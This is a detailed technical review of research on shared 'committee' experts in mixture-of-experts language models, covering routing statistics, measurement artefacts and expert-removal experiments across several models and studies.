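Wang and colleagues also say that committees appear in the early layers, consolidate in the middle layers and become bottlenecks in the deep layers. Averages over the first, middle and last third of each model do not support this. The committees' share is almost flat in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (44%, 44% and 42%), rises in the middle of Qwen3 (34%, 40% and 34%) and falls in the middle of OLMoE (29%, 22% and 28%).

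Routing can be concentrated in a few experts without the same experts being reused across domains. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that very few experts handled over half of the routing decisions in DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model, but described those experts as specialised by domain. The committee differs in that its experts overlap between domains.

Developers commonly add a load-balancing loss to training, a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest, based on the committees' dominance, that this penalty works against the model's natural way of organising itself and wastes computation. They did not train any models, so this is a conjecture.

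### Changing the number of active experts

A core that does general work should not depend much on $k$, the number of experts the router may select. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of OLMoE, which normally uses $k = 8$, with $k$ set to 4, 6, 12 and 16. On average, 39% of the committee members found at $k = 8$ remained at $k = 6$, and 17% remained at $k = 4$. Fewer than 30% remained at $k = 12$ and $k = 16$.

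Wang and colleagues conclude that the core is not an artefact of one setting but is "not completely rigid". That reading is generous, because most of the core's members changed at each of the other settings. However, at every value of $k$, a committee of about one to four experts still received far more weight per expert than the rest. The test therefore supports concentration but is evidence against a fixed set of core experts.

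The low retention may be weaker evidence about the model in normal use, because the team presumably ran the model itself with a different number of active experts. Merely including more experts in the analysis would barely change the rank of those already near the top. Changing the number of active experts changes the input to every later layer, and the model may route differently when run in a way it was not trained for.

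### A test on web text

Exam questions share a format, which could make their routing look more alike than it is. Wang and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. They used 100 passages of up to 512 tokens in each of ten languages, and treated four groups of languages as the domains: European (German, Spanish, French and Portuguese), Asian (Chinese, Hindi and Japanese), Middle Eastern (Arabic) and other (English and Russian). With four groups, an expert meets the 80% threshold only if it is in the top six for all of them.

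In the 14 layers the paper reports, committees have one to four members and hold between 12% and 66% of the routing mass. They hold more than half in three of those layers. The highest shares are in layers 1 and 25, which is surprising because *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that specialisation by language is strongest in early and late layers, while experts in the middle layers are used for all languages. Merging several languages into one group may have hidden some of the differences.

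Wang and colleagues take the C4 run as confirmation that the committee is not specific to MMLU. They do not compare the committees' members, but their tables allow the comparison. The C4 and MMLU committees share no members in six of the 14 layers and exactly one in each of the other eight. So 8 of the 32 MMLU committee members remain in the C4 committees. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but three quarters of the supposed core changed with the text. In layer 11, the only member of the C4 committee is expert 16, which was one of the peripheral experts on MMLU.

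Some of the missing members may still receive many tokens from web text and be excluded only by the Pareto rule. Even so, the C4 run fits a weaker claim better than the one in the paper's title. The weaker claim is that, for any one kind of text, routing concentrates on a few experts that serve all its subdivisions, but these may be largely different experts for another kind of text.

Some of the C4 figures are also unreliable. The paper reports that an average committee member has 13 to 45 times the weight of an average non-member, but 12 of the 14 ratios do not match the shares printed beside them, and seven are too high by exactly 10, 20 or 30. Recalculating from the shares gives a range of about 8 to 34. The MMLU ratios match their shares.

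### Which words go to the committee

To find out what the committees do, Wang and colleagues looked at individual tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3. They linked a token to a committee expert if it repeatedly activated that expert in at least three domains. Question marks and words that frame a question, such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose", went to the same few committee experts across domains. Common function words such as "the", "a" and "in" also went to overlapping sets of committee experts. Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon were spread over many experts, depending on context.

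This is the basis for the claim that the core handles reasoning and syntax while other experts provide specialised knowledge. The part about syntax is plausible, though a router that sends "the" to the same expert in every subject may just be responding to the word itself. The part about reasoning is much weaker. "Suppose" often introduces a problem that needs reasoning, but the expert that processes the word need not do any of that reasoning.

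The evidence for recruitment is even weaker. A chemical symbol rarely occurs in three of the nine domains, so it was unlikely to be marked in the grid however it was routed. If chemistry had its own specialists, its symbols should also go consistently to the same few experts. They are spread over many, as one would expect if there were no such specialists, at least at the level of whole experts. The counts for layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite support recruitment slightly better, since some experts there entered the top six for only a few domains, but they do not show what those experts contributed.

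### Switching the committee off

These results don't show whether a model needs its committees. To test that, Wang and colleagues disabled committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. They suppressed the members' routing weights, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and gave the model the MMLU questions again. The table shows their results for all 11 layers they tested, along with the share of routing mass each committee held.

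| Layer | Experts disabled | Share of routing mass | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 34.8% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | 56.7% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
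| 20 | 2 | 34.3% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 2 | 46.3% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

In the three layers that the main text presents (2, 10 and 26), the share of correct answers falls from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gives no answer to more than a third of the questions. Disabling a single expert in layer 21 leaves only 5% of answers correct. At first glance, these results are strong evidence that the experts are necessary.

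However, the damage from removing a committee depends far more on the layer's position than on the committee's share of the routing mass. Removing four experts with 66.3% of the mass in layer 3 did less harm than removing one expert with 22.1% in layer 21. If committees mattered because they handle most of the routing mass, removing the larger shares should have done more harm. Late layers may instead be sensitive to any disturbance because few layers remain to correct it, in which case removing other experts there might do similar harm.

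The accuracy is also too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. Guessing among four options gives 25% correct, but after the masking in layer 26, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct (0.03 out of 0.62). The model has probably stopped producing usable answers, perhaps by losing the required format. Rescaling could contribute to this. In layer 19, the remaining experts held 29.5% of the weight, so bringing their total back to 1 more than triples the weight of each. Some of the damage may therefore come from amplifying these experts rather than from removing the committee.

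Wang and colleagues acknowledge the most important gap, which is that they did not compare the committees with random sets of experts or with non-committee experts that the model uses equally often. Without those controls, the test cannot distinguish the importance of the committee from the fragility of the layer. They also report only one score for MMLU as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether performance fell equally in mathematics and law.

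The paper lists other limits. It covers three models with similar routing designs and relies mainly on MMLU, so its findings may not apply to conversation, coding, tool use or reasoning over many steps. It also does not examine how committees emerge during training. The masking covers only one of the three models, so the paper has no evidence that the committees are necessary in OLMoE or Qwen3.

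## How much of that pattern comes from the way it was measured?

The argument for a standing committee relies on concentrated routing and overlap between domains. Some concentration is unavoidable because an MoE layer selects only $k$ experts per token. CommitteeAudit recorded routing at only one position in each prompt, which may explain some of the overlap.

### What an even split would look like

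Suppose a layer with $E$ experts always selects the same $k$ and gives each of them the same weight, $1/k$. Only pairs with one selected and one unselected expert differ, so the Gini coefficient reduces to

$$G = \frac{2k(E-k)\cdot\frac{1}{k}}{2E} = 1 - \frac{k}{E}.$$

The table compares this baseline with the coefficients that Wang, Xu and colleagues report.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
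|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected, out of all experts | 8 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 8 of 128 |
| Gini coefficient under an even split | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| Reported Gini coefficient, average over layers | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 |
| Implied Gini coefficient among the $k$ experts | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The reported averages are only 0.01 to 0.02 above the value for an even split. If all the weight falls on the same $k$ experts, the remaining inequality among them is mild, as the last row shows. For example, six experts with shares of 24%, 20%, 17%, 15%, 13% and 11% have a Gini coefficient of 0.15.

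A Gini coefficient above 0.9 is still evidence that the domains reuse the same experts. If each of the nine domains used six experts of its own, the averaged coefficient in DeepSeek-V2-Lite would be only 0.16. But the Jaccard overlap already measures that reuse, so the Gini coefficient adds little further evidence.

The committees' shares have a similar baseline, since a committee of $c$ experts would receive $c/k$ of the routing mass under an even split. Four experts of six would receive 66.7%, and the committee of four in layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite receives 66.3%. Some committees clearly exceed the baseline. The single member in OLMoE's first layer receives 21.5%, compared with 12.5% under an even split, and the two members in layer 25 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite receive 46.3%, compared with 33.3%. Over all 90 layers, committees receive on average about 18% more than their even share. Some excess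 is expected because the selection rule favours the highest-ranked experts.

The large ratios between members and non-members come mostly from the same source. An even split gives a ratio of $(E-c)/(k-c)$. For the most concentrated committee, this is 30, and the reported ratio is 36. The even-split ratio is above 1 for every possible $k$, so the committees' advantage when the team changed the number of active experts in OLMoE is weaker evidence of concentration than it first appears.

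It is also unclear which weights the shares are computed from. The paper describes using the router's full set of weights, which includes a nonzero weight for every expert. Yet its appendix reports that the fraction of "used" experts falls as low as 12% in OLMoE, 9% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6% in Qwen3, and those figures match $k/E$. The team probably set all weights outside the top $k$ to zero, perhaps after averaging over each domain. If so, the shares leave out any weight on lower-ranked experts, and the committees' true share of the routing mass is smaller than reported.

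After these corrections, the strong result is that different domains use nearly the same $k$ experts at the point where CommitteeAudit measured them. The weight is spread fairly evenly among those experts.

### One token per question

That point was the last token of each question, but the paper does not give the prompt format. Evaluations on MMLU commonly end every prompt with "Answer:", and prompts for chat models usually end with fixed markers that open the model's reply. In either format, the final token would be the same for mathematics and law questions. Even if the prompts ended with the text of the last answer option, the model would still be about to produce a letter from A to D, whatever the subject.

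Averaging could then turn a moderate tendency to select the same experts into near-perfect overlap. Suppose a layer selects 8 of 128 experts, and eight particular experts each process 60% of the final tokens while the remaining selections are spread evenly. Two questions would share about three experts on average, for an overlap of roughly 0.23. But the same eight would rank highest in every domain, so the overlap between domains would be 1.

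The run on web text is a partial check, because those passages had no common prompt. All 14 reported layers still had at least one expert in the top six for all four language groups. Random lists would produce such an expert in about one layer in 200. So a shared prompt ending cannot be the whole explanation, although complete passages may often have ended alike, in a full stop. However, three quarters of the committee members changed, which suggests that the kind of text, or the way it ends, matters a great deal.

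Measurements at every token position show much weaker concentration. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, recorded routing on open-ended questions for chat models. One of their models was Qwen3-30B, which also has committees on MMLU. If $p_e$ is the fraction of tokens that select expert $e$, two independently routed tokens share on average

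$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e^2$$

of their experts. This came to 0.119 for Qwen3-30B, where equally popular experts would give 0.063. A single expert that every token selected would contribute 0.125 by itself, more than the whole measured value. A committee of three equally popular experts, a common size in Qwen3, could reach that value only if each member processed at most about 45% of tokens. These are averages over layers, so a few layers may still have an expert that is almost always active.

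*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Over batches of ordinary validation text, the Gini coefficient of expert use was 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. The model's design differs from those in the committee study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that sparse routing does not always produce coefficients near 0.9 when expert use is measured over many tokens.

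Narrow text can also concentrate routing at all positions. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 complete C programs from one prompt that asked for a sorting function. In one middle layer, one of the 256 experts was among the eight selected for 67% of tokens, while another was never selected. Because all the programs came from a single prompt, these results don't show whether the same expert would be selected as often on other tasks.

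A committee at one position is also compatible with load balancing. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the balancing objective depends only on aggregate routing statistics. If an expert in Qwen3 processed the last token of every 100-token prompt and 6.25% of all other tokens, which is the average rate, it would process 7.2% of tokens overall. That is hardly enough for the penalty to matter. The committees are therefore weak evidence for the suggestion by Wang, Xu and colleagues that load balancing works against the model's natural organisation.

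### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a more general explanation that applies to any prompt format. The router is linear, so if $P$ is its matrix and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden-state vectors of tokens $i$ and $j$, the tokens' scores differ by $P(h_i - h_j)$. If the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too.

Their Proposition 1 makes this more precise by taking account of how hidden states are distributed. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the hidden states' size in a body of text. Then

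$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The norm $\|P\Pi_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can magnify a difference along those main directions. The second term covers differences in all other directions. The proof splits $h_i - h_j$ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 1,200 of 2,048 directions counted as main directions, the remaining part of the difference was close to zero.

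The team compared all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text, using the middle layers of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. In the abstract, the team calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but this result supports only sufficiency.

Similar scores can still produce different selections, because a small change can swap the order of two experts near the cut-off. When the team kept only the 1,200 largest directions in one layer, the top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The committee study similarly had stable experts at the top of each list and more variation in the remaining places. The top places seem to depend on large components of the hidden state, which are the ones that different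 subjects are most likely to share.

### What load balancing does to a shared direction

If all hidden states had a large component in common, one would expect the same experts to win every time. Load balancing counteracts this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. They use a simplified balancing loss,

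$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}(Ph_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2,$$

which is the squared distance between the average routing weights and perfectly even use ($\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones). When the scores are small, softmax is approximately linear: each expert's weight is $1/E$ plus $1/E$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. The individual parts cancel in the average over tokens, which leaves

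$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} \approx \frac{1}{E^2}\left\|P\mu - \overline{P\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\right\|^2,$$

where $\overline{P\mu}$ is the average entry of $P\mu$. The loss is smallest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Softmax and top-$k$ selection ignore a constant added to all scores, so the shared direction then has no influence on routing.

For example, take two experts, $k = 1$, and two tokens with a shared part $(10, 0)$ and individual parts $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. If the router's rows are $(0.3, 1)$ for expert A and $(0, -1)$ for expert B, A and B score 4 and −1 on the first token and 2 and 1 on the second, so the router sends both tokens to A. If training changes B's row to $(0.3, -1)$, the scores become 4 and 2 on the first token and 2 and 4 on the second, so the router sends the first token to A and the second to B.

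In a real model the balancing loss competes with the main training objective, so the router should only partly suppress the shared direction. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with such a loss, hidden states became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not. The router also responded only weakly to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without the loss, did not show this suppression. The comparison at most suggests that the loss causes the suppression, because Trinity-Mini also had a different optimiser and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth.

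This result narrows the possible causes of a committee, because a component common to all text should have little effect on a well-balanced router. A component common to the ends of exam questions but rare in the training data overall could still determine which experts the router selects there. The result therefore fits a committee specific to one kind of input better than one used for all inputs.

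### Prompts and generated text

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found an extreme case of overlap in gpt-oss-20b. They gave it a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. While the model processed these texts, its later layers selected nearly the same experts for both. Once the model began to answer the question, the experts it selected diverged from those it had selected for the passage.

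They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, chosen by how often they were used on a single handwritten paragraph. Reducing up to two layers this way raised the loss on prompts about four different topics by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when the text included generated answers, so the discarded experts were quite important for answering, though dispensable for processing the prompt.

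The team hypothesises that this happens because gpt-oss-20b opens every reply with the same fixed tokens, so its last layers prepare for the same output whatever the question. Removing the chat template reduced the overlap, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model without reasoning training, had no comparable collapse. Exam prompts that all call for a single-letter answer could produce a similar effect in the committee study, though no one has tested this in that study's three models.

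Results from another model, Ling-mini, are a further reason for caution about prompts. The team compared pairs of requests, such as requests for the same explanation in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical within each pair during the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

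They also passed solutions to 30 competition problems, written by different models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that covered 80% of selections. The overlap between sets was about 0.6, both for solutions to different problems by the same model and for solutions to the same problem by different models. Sets of this size overlap heavily by chance, so this result does not by itself indicate a large common core. If all experts were selected equally often, each set would hold 80% of them, and two random sets would overlap by 0.67.

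### From token identity to context

An older explanation attributed routing mostly to the token itself. The 2024 paper on OpenMoE, an early open MoE model with 32 experts, reported that specialisation was "context-independent": a given word went to the same experts whatever surrounded it. On that account, domains share experts because they share common words. Hayashi and colleagues note that the analysis covered only one layer and pooled each token's routing over a whole dataset, without checking whether the same token went to the same experts in different contexts.

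For their sorting programs, the table shows the average Jaccard overlap in each layer between the experts selected at matching positions in two programs that compile to different code. Choosing experts at random would give an overlap of 0.016.

| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First (0) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

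In the first layer, routing depends mostly on the token. By the middle layers, a token's experts overlap less from one context to another, and different tokens have more experts in common. All the programs perform the same task, so these figures probably understate the influence of context. For pairs of programs that branched from a common beginning, the overlap at matching tokens fell from 0.58 just after the branch to 0.29 after 200 steps.

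Larger changes in context have clearer effects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about coding. In gpt-oss-20b, the two occurrences shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE's result came from too little training. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, 86% of the experts selected for "bank" differed between a river and a financial context, and the few selected in both were associated with determiners and other function words.

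Context also appears to affect routing at the end of an output. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, recorded routing in Qwen models as they predicted the token that ends a reply, using many replies to each of ten mathematics problems. The predicted token was always the same, but more than 95% of a reply's nearest neighbours in routing were replies to the same problem. The study did not control for the token the model was processing, which may have differed between problems. The experts used for different problems could also overlap heavily, since a few distinctive ones would be enough to identify the problem.

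Token identity thus explains early layers well and later layers partly. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the neurons inside experts, where common tokens account for some of the sharing between domains, but most of the difference between domains remains.

### Could the shared direction be the core?

A geometric explanation of routing does not by itself rule out a real core. The router's only information about a token is its hidden state, so similar hidden states will lead to similar experts in any MoE model of this kind, whether it has a real core or separate specialists for each subject. Proposition 1 explains how the router comes to select the same experts, but not what those experts do with their input.

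Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect shared information, which may come from similar syntax in the datasets or from the model's internal computation. If the shared component of the hidden states represents, for example, the fact that a multiple-choice answer is due, and the committee's experts help turn that into a letter, then those experts are doing shared work, but they would form a core for answering exam questions, which is much narrower than a core for reasoning.

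Similar inputs also do not make experts interchangeable. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) compared the directions spanned by the hidden states that different experts receive. In six MoE models, these directions differed about as much between two experts as within a single expert's inputs. But the experts that the router selected fitted the token better than alternatives that were used equally often, in all 18 layers they examined.

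Adding the lower-ranked experts in a selection when the higher-ranked ones were already active improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Experts can therefore receive heavily overlapping inputs and still contribute separately to the output.

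## What happens when the supposed core is removed?

The committee study reported severe damage from disabling a few heavily used experts, but it had no control experiment. Other teams have since removed experts from MoE models more carefully, and their results range from almost no effect to total collapse.

### Expert families in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues tested Command A+, which is far larger than the three models in the committee study. They recorded how the router distributed labelled texts among the experts, then chose six families of 16 experts each, for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each family holds the experts with the highest lift, a measure of how strongly an expert favours one kind of text over the rest. The team pre-registered the families and their expected roles before removing anything.

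A family is a list of expert numbers, and the mask disables the experts with those numbers in every layer. A family counted as a module if removing it did more harm than the random control and did at most a third as much harm to other text as to its own. A stricter version applied this test to the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. The table gives the rise in loss per token.

| Family | Rise on its own text | Upper limit for random sets | Largest rise elsewhere | Module on the raw figures | Module on the stricter rule |
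|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, by 0.002 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, by 0.009 | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Only Arabic passed both versions. Removing its family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia articles about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The released model stores its expert weights in a compressed 4-bit form. The result was almost the same in the uncompressed version, where the average loss rose by 1.81, also about a sixfold increase in perplexity.

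The other verdicts depended on how the team measured the damage. The Spanish family looked selective on a set of translated passages but not on Wikipedia. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a harder and broader version of MMLU. The family was therefore not selective when measured by accuracy, though it was when measured by the probability of the correct solution. The accuracy tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the drops amount to about four and nine questions. Removing the code family left accuracy on 60 programming tasks unchanged but raised the loss on the text of the problems by 1.29 and on mathematical text by 0.62.

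The one-third rule fails to compare side effects with the random control. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, but removing random sets can raise it by up to 0.64. The apparent link between the two languages may therefore be the ordinary effect of losing 16 experts. The two families share two experts, exactly the number expected by chance. So Command A+ could be somewhat more modular than the count of one family in six suggests.

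### The shared experts of Command A+

The same study also masked up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across all kinds of text. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by only about 0.11. Masking the 16 mathematics experts did as much damage. Salomone and colleagues conclude that the shared core is redundant. But they report no results from masking random sets of 32 experts for comparison, and the shared expert built into the model stayed active throughout, so it could have done much of the common work.

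They also found routing only mildly concentrated. The busiest 64 of the 128 experts held about 62% of the routing mass, compared with 50% under even use. This figure may understate the concentration within each layer, because the paper appears to add up the mass for each expert number over all 32 layers, although expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in the next. If eight experts took half the mass in every layer, but their numbers were unrelated from layer to layer, the busiest half of the numbers would hold 62% of the total, as in Command A+.

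In that invented case, the 32 busiest expert numbers would cover slightly less than half of the core experts. The masking test shows that Command A+ tolerates the loss of a quarter of its routed experts, including many busy ones. The test is weaker evidence about a core whose expert numbers differ from layer to layer, the kind the committee study describes.

The reuse of experts across languages and tasks differed between two models. In Command A+, the top experts for languages and those for capabilities had a Jaccard overlap of 0.40, not far below the 0.49 between one language and another. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between languages and tasks was only 0.19, whereas the committee study had found 0.87 between exam subjects in the same model.

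### One expert at one token

Engmann and colleagues asked whether heavy use predicts importance at all. They took 200 positions in Wikipedia text and ranked the experts active at each one by a usage statistic. They removed the highest-ranked expert, restored it, removed the lowest-ranked one and compared the two changes in loss. If $D$ is the first change minus the second, the size of the effect is

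$$d = \frac{\overline{D}}{s_D},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average over positions and $s_D$ the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

The team tried four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average weight when selected, the size of its output and how much that output varies. They tested each statistic in five layers of each model (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 tests. All the effects were below 0.23, and none met the team's criterion for significance, which corrected for the number of tests and required confirmation from a second, rank-based test.

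With 200 positions, however, an effect has to reach about 0.22 to pass the corrected threshold, and a true effect of 0.15 would miss it about four times in five. An expert's output size also had a positive effect in 14 of its 15 tests, averaging about 0.07, so a very weak relation is more likely than none. How often the router selects an expert is the statistic closest to the idea of a core, but its average effect was only 0.03.

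To show that the method could detect a real effect, the team repeated it with the weight the router gave each expert at that particular token. In OLMoE's last layer the effect was 0.231, which they count as real. They dismiss a nearly identical effect of 0.222, for output variation in Qwen's last layer, because the rank-based test gave p = 0.036. But the OLMoE result also fails that test, with p = 0.019 against its corrected threshold of 0.01, so the two results should be accepted or rejected together. In either case, usage statistics poorly predict what happens at a single token.

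This doesn't make busy experts unimportant overall. The test compares experts that are already active at a token, so it leaves out how often each one is active. Ignoring effects on later tokens, the total harm from removing expert $e$ is roughly

$$H_e = f_e \cdot \mathbb{E}[\Delta L_e \mid e \text{ active}],$$

where $f_e$ is the fraction of tokens that use it. If two experts each save 0.02 of loss per use, one that serves 60% of tokens contributes 0.012 and one that serves 5% contributes 0.001. A busy expert can be twelve times as important in total without mattering more at any given token.

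Removing several experts at once gives stronger evidence against necessity. In OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token, the team removed up to seven of them at one position, starting with those of highest weight. That would remove nearly any committee active there. With seven experts gone, the average rise in loss was between 0.02 and 0.08 in five of the six layers tested, and 0.43 in the last layer. The median rise in the last layer was still below 0.02, but loss rose by at least 2.6 for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. The team tested no layers between the tenth and the sixteenth, so the larger effect may begin before the last layer.

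*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a similar result. It removed one expert that the router had selected for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and compared the damage with that from removing a matched expert. Across 64 prompts per concept, it found no reliable selective damage. However, the model was already 99.98% certain on the clock-time prompts, which left little room for a drop.

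### Super experts

Some experts do matter a great deal, but frequency of use does not identify them. *Ban&Pick* (2025) removed the experts that a model used most for mathematics. Most of these removals hardly changed the model's output, but three changed it a lot. Hu and colleagues likewise found strong effects from a small number of experts, scattered across the layers of three models.

The most extreme cases come from Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They looked for experts whose outputs contain enormous values, which they called super experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts had maximum values of 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest was 63.5. They measured accuracy on nine tasks with and without the super experts. As a control, they removed the same number of random experts from the same layers.

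| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super experts | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average accuracy, intact | 70.2% | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Without super experts | 55.0% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| Without random experts | 70.2% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| School mathematics, intact | 89.6% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| School mathematics, without super experts | 42.4% | 9.8% | 24.3% |

The damage was worse when the models had to reason at length. Qwen3's average on hard mathematics, science and programming problems fell from 69% to 4%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with ten super experts, fell from 76% to 2%. On one set of mathematics problems, the output nearly always repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Yet DeepSeek-R1's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so it could still predict ordinary prose fairly well.

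Su and colleagues trace the damage to the first token of the text. In Qwen3, the router gives this token exceptionally high scores for the three super experts, which sit in three consecutive early layers. Each expert adds extreme values, called massive activations, to the token's residual stream, and these persist through nearly all later layers. In those layers, attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which makes it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve can put that weight on the first token. Without the super experts, the massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90%.

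Super experts resemble a core in some ways. Removing them harms every task the team tried, with Qwen3 losing 4% of its accuracy on easy science questions and 53% on school mathematics. They are also the same experts for every dataset, and further training after the initial stage does not change which ones they are. But their main effect is on one token per text, so a count over all tokens could easily place them in the periphery. None of Qwen3's three super experts belongs to the committee in its layer, whichever way the two papers number the layers.

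Super experts also probably do not carry shared computation in the sense the hypothesis needs. Their effect comes from the first token in the text, which often has no relevant meaning, and the mechanism looks much the same for a poem and a proof. An output that hardly varies with the text cannot carry much information about the problem in it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes Softpick, a replacement for the usual attention formula that removes both sinks and massive activations without reducing what the model can represent. This suggests that super experts meet a need that standard attention creates whatever the text.

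Su and colleagues acknowledge that sinks may hold some global information about the text. One could test this by averaging a super expert's output on the first token over many texts and replacing the expert with that fixed average. If accuracy recovered, the model would need only the expert's constant contribution, not anything the expert computes from the input.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice an experimenter can make.

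| Study | Model | Experts removed | Remaining weights | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1–4 in one layer | Rescaled | None | MMLU from 39% to 3–19% |
| Salomone and colleagues | Command A+ | Up to 32 in every layer | Replacements added, then rescaled | None for the shared experts | MMLU-Pro down by 0.11 |
| Engmann and colleagues | OLMoE | Up to 7 in one layer, at one token | Unchanged | None for this test | Loss up by 0.02–0.08, or 0.43 in the last layer |
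| Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 super experts | Experts skipped | Random, same layers | MMLU from 55% to 42% |

The number of layers masked cannot explain the conflict, because the study that found mild damage masked every layer, while the committee study masked only one at a time. A difference between the models could explain part of it, since Command A+ is about fourteen times the size of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and may have more spare capacity.

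The two studies of DeepSeek-V2-Lite are harder to reconcile. Removing both super experts cut the model's MMLU accuracy by about a quarter. In the committee study, disabling a single expert in layer 21 cut it by seven eighths. None of the masked committees contains a super expert, so attention sinks do not easily explain the larger drop. An apparently ordinary expert is unlikely to matter so much more than the two most critical ones identified so far in this model, so the difference more likely comes from how the experts were removed.

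Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, show how much the method can matter. DeepSeek-V2-Lite computes weights over all 64 routed experts and leaves the selected six as they are, so they add up to less than 1. If $m_T$ is their total and $m_D$ the part belonging to disabled experts, rescaling the survivors to add up to 1 multiplies each by

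$$A = \frac{1}{m_T - m_D}.$$

Suppose the six expert weights total 0.40 and the mask removes an expert with a weight of 0.10. The remaining weights total 0.30, and rescaling them to total 1 makes each remaining expert's output 3.3 times as strong, a strength that never occurred in training.

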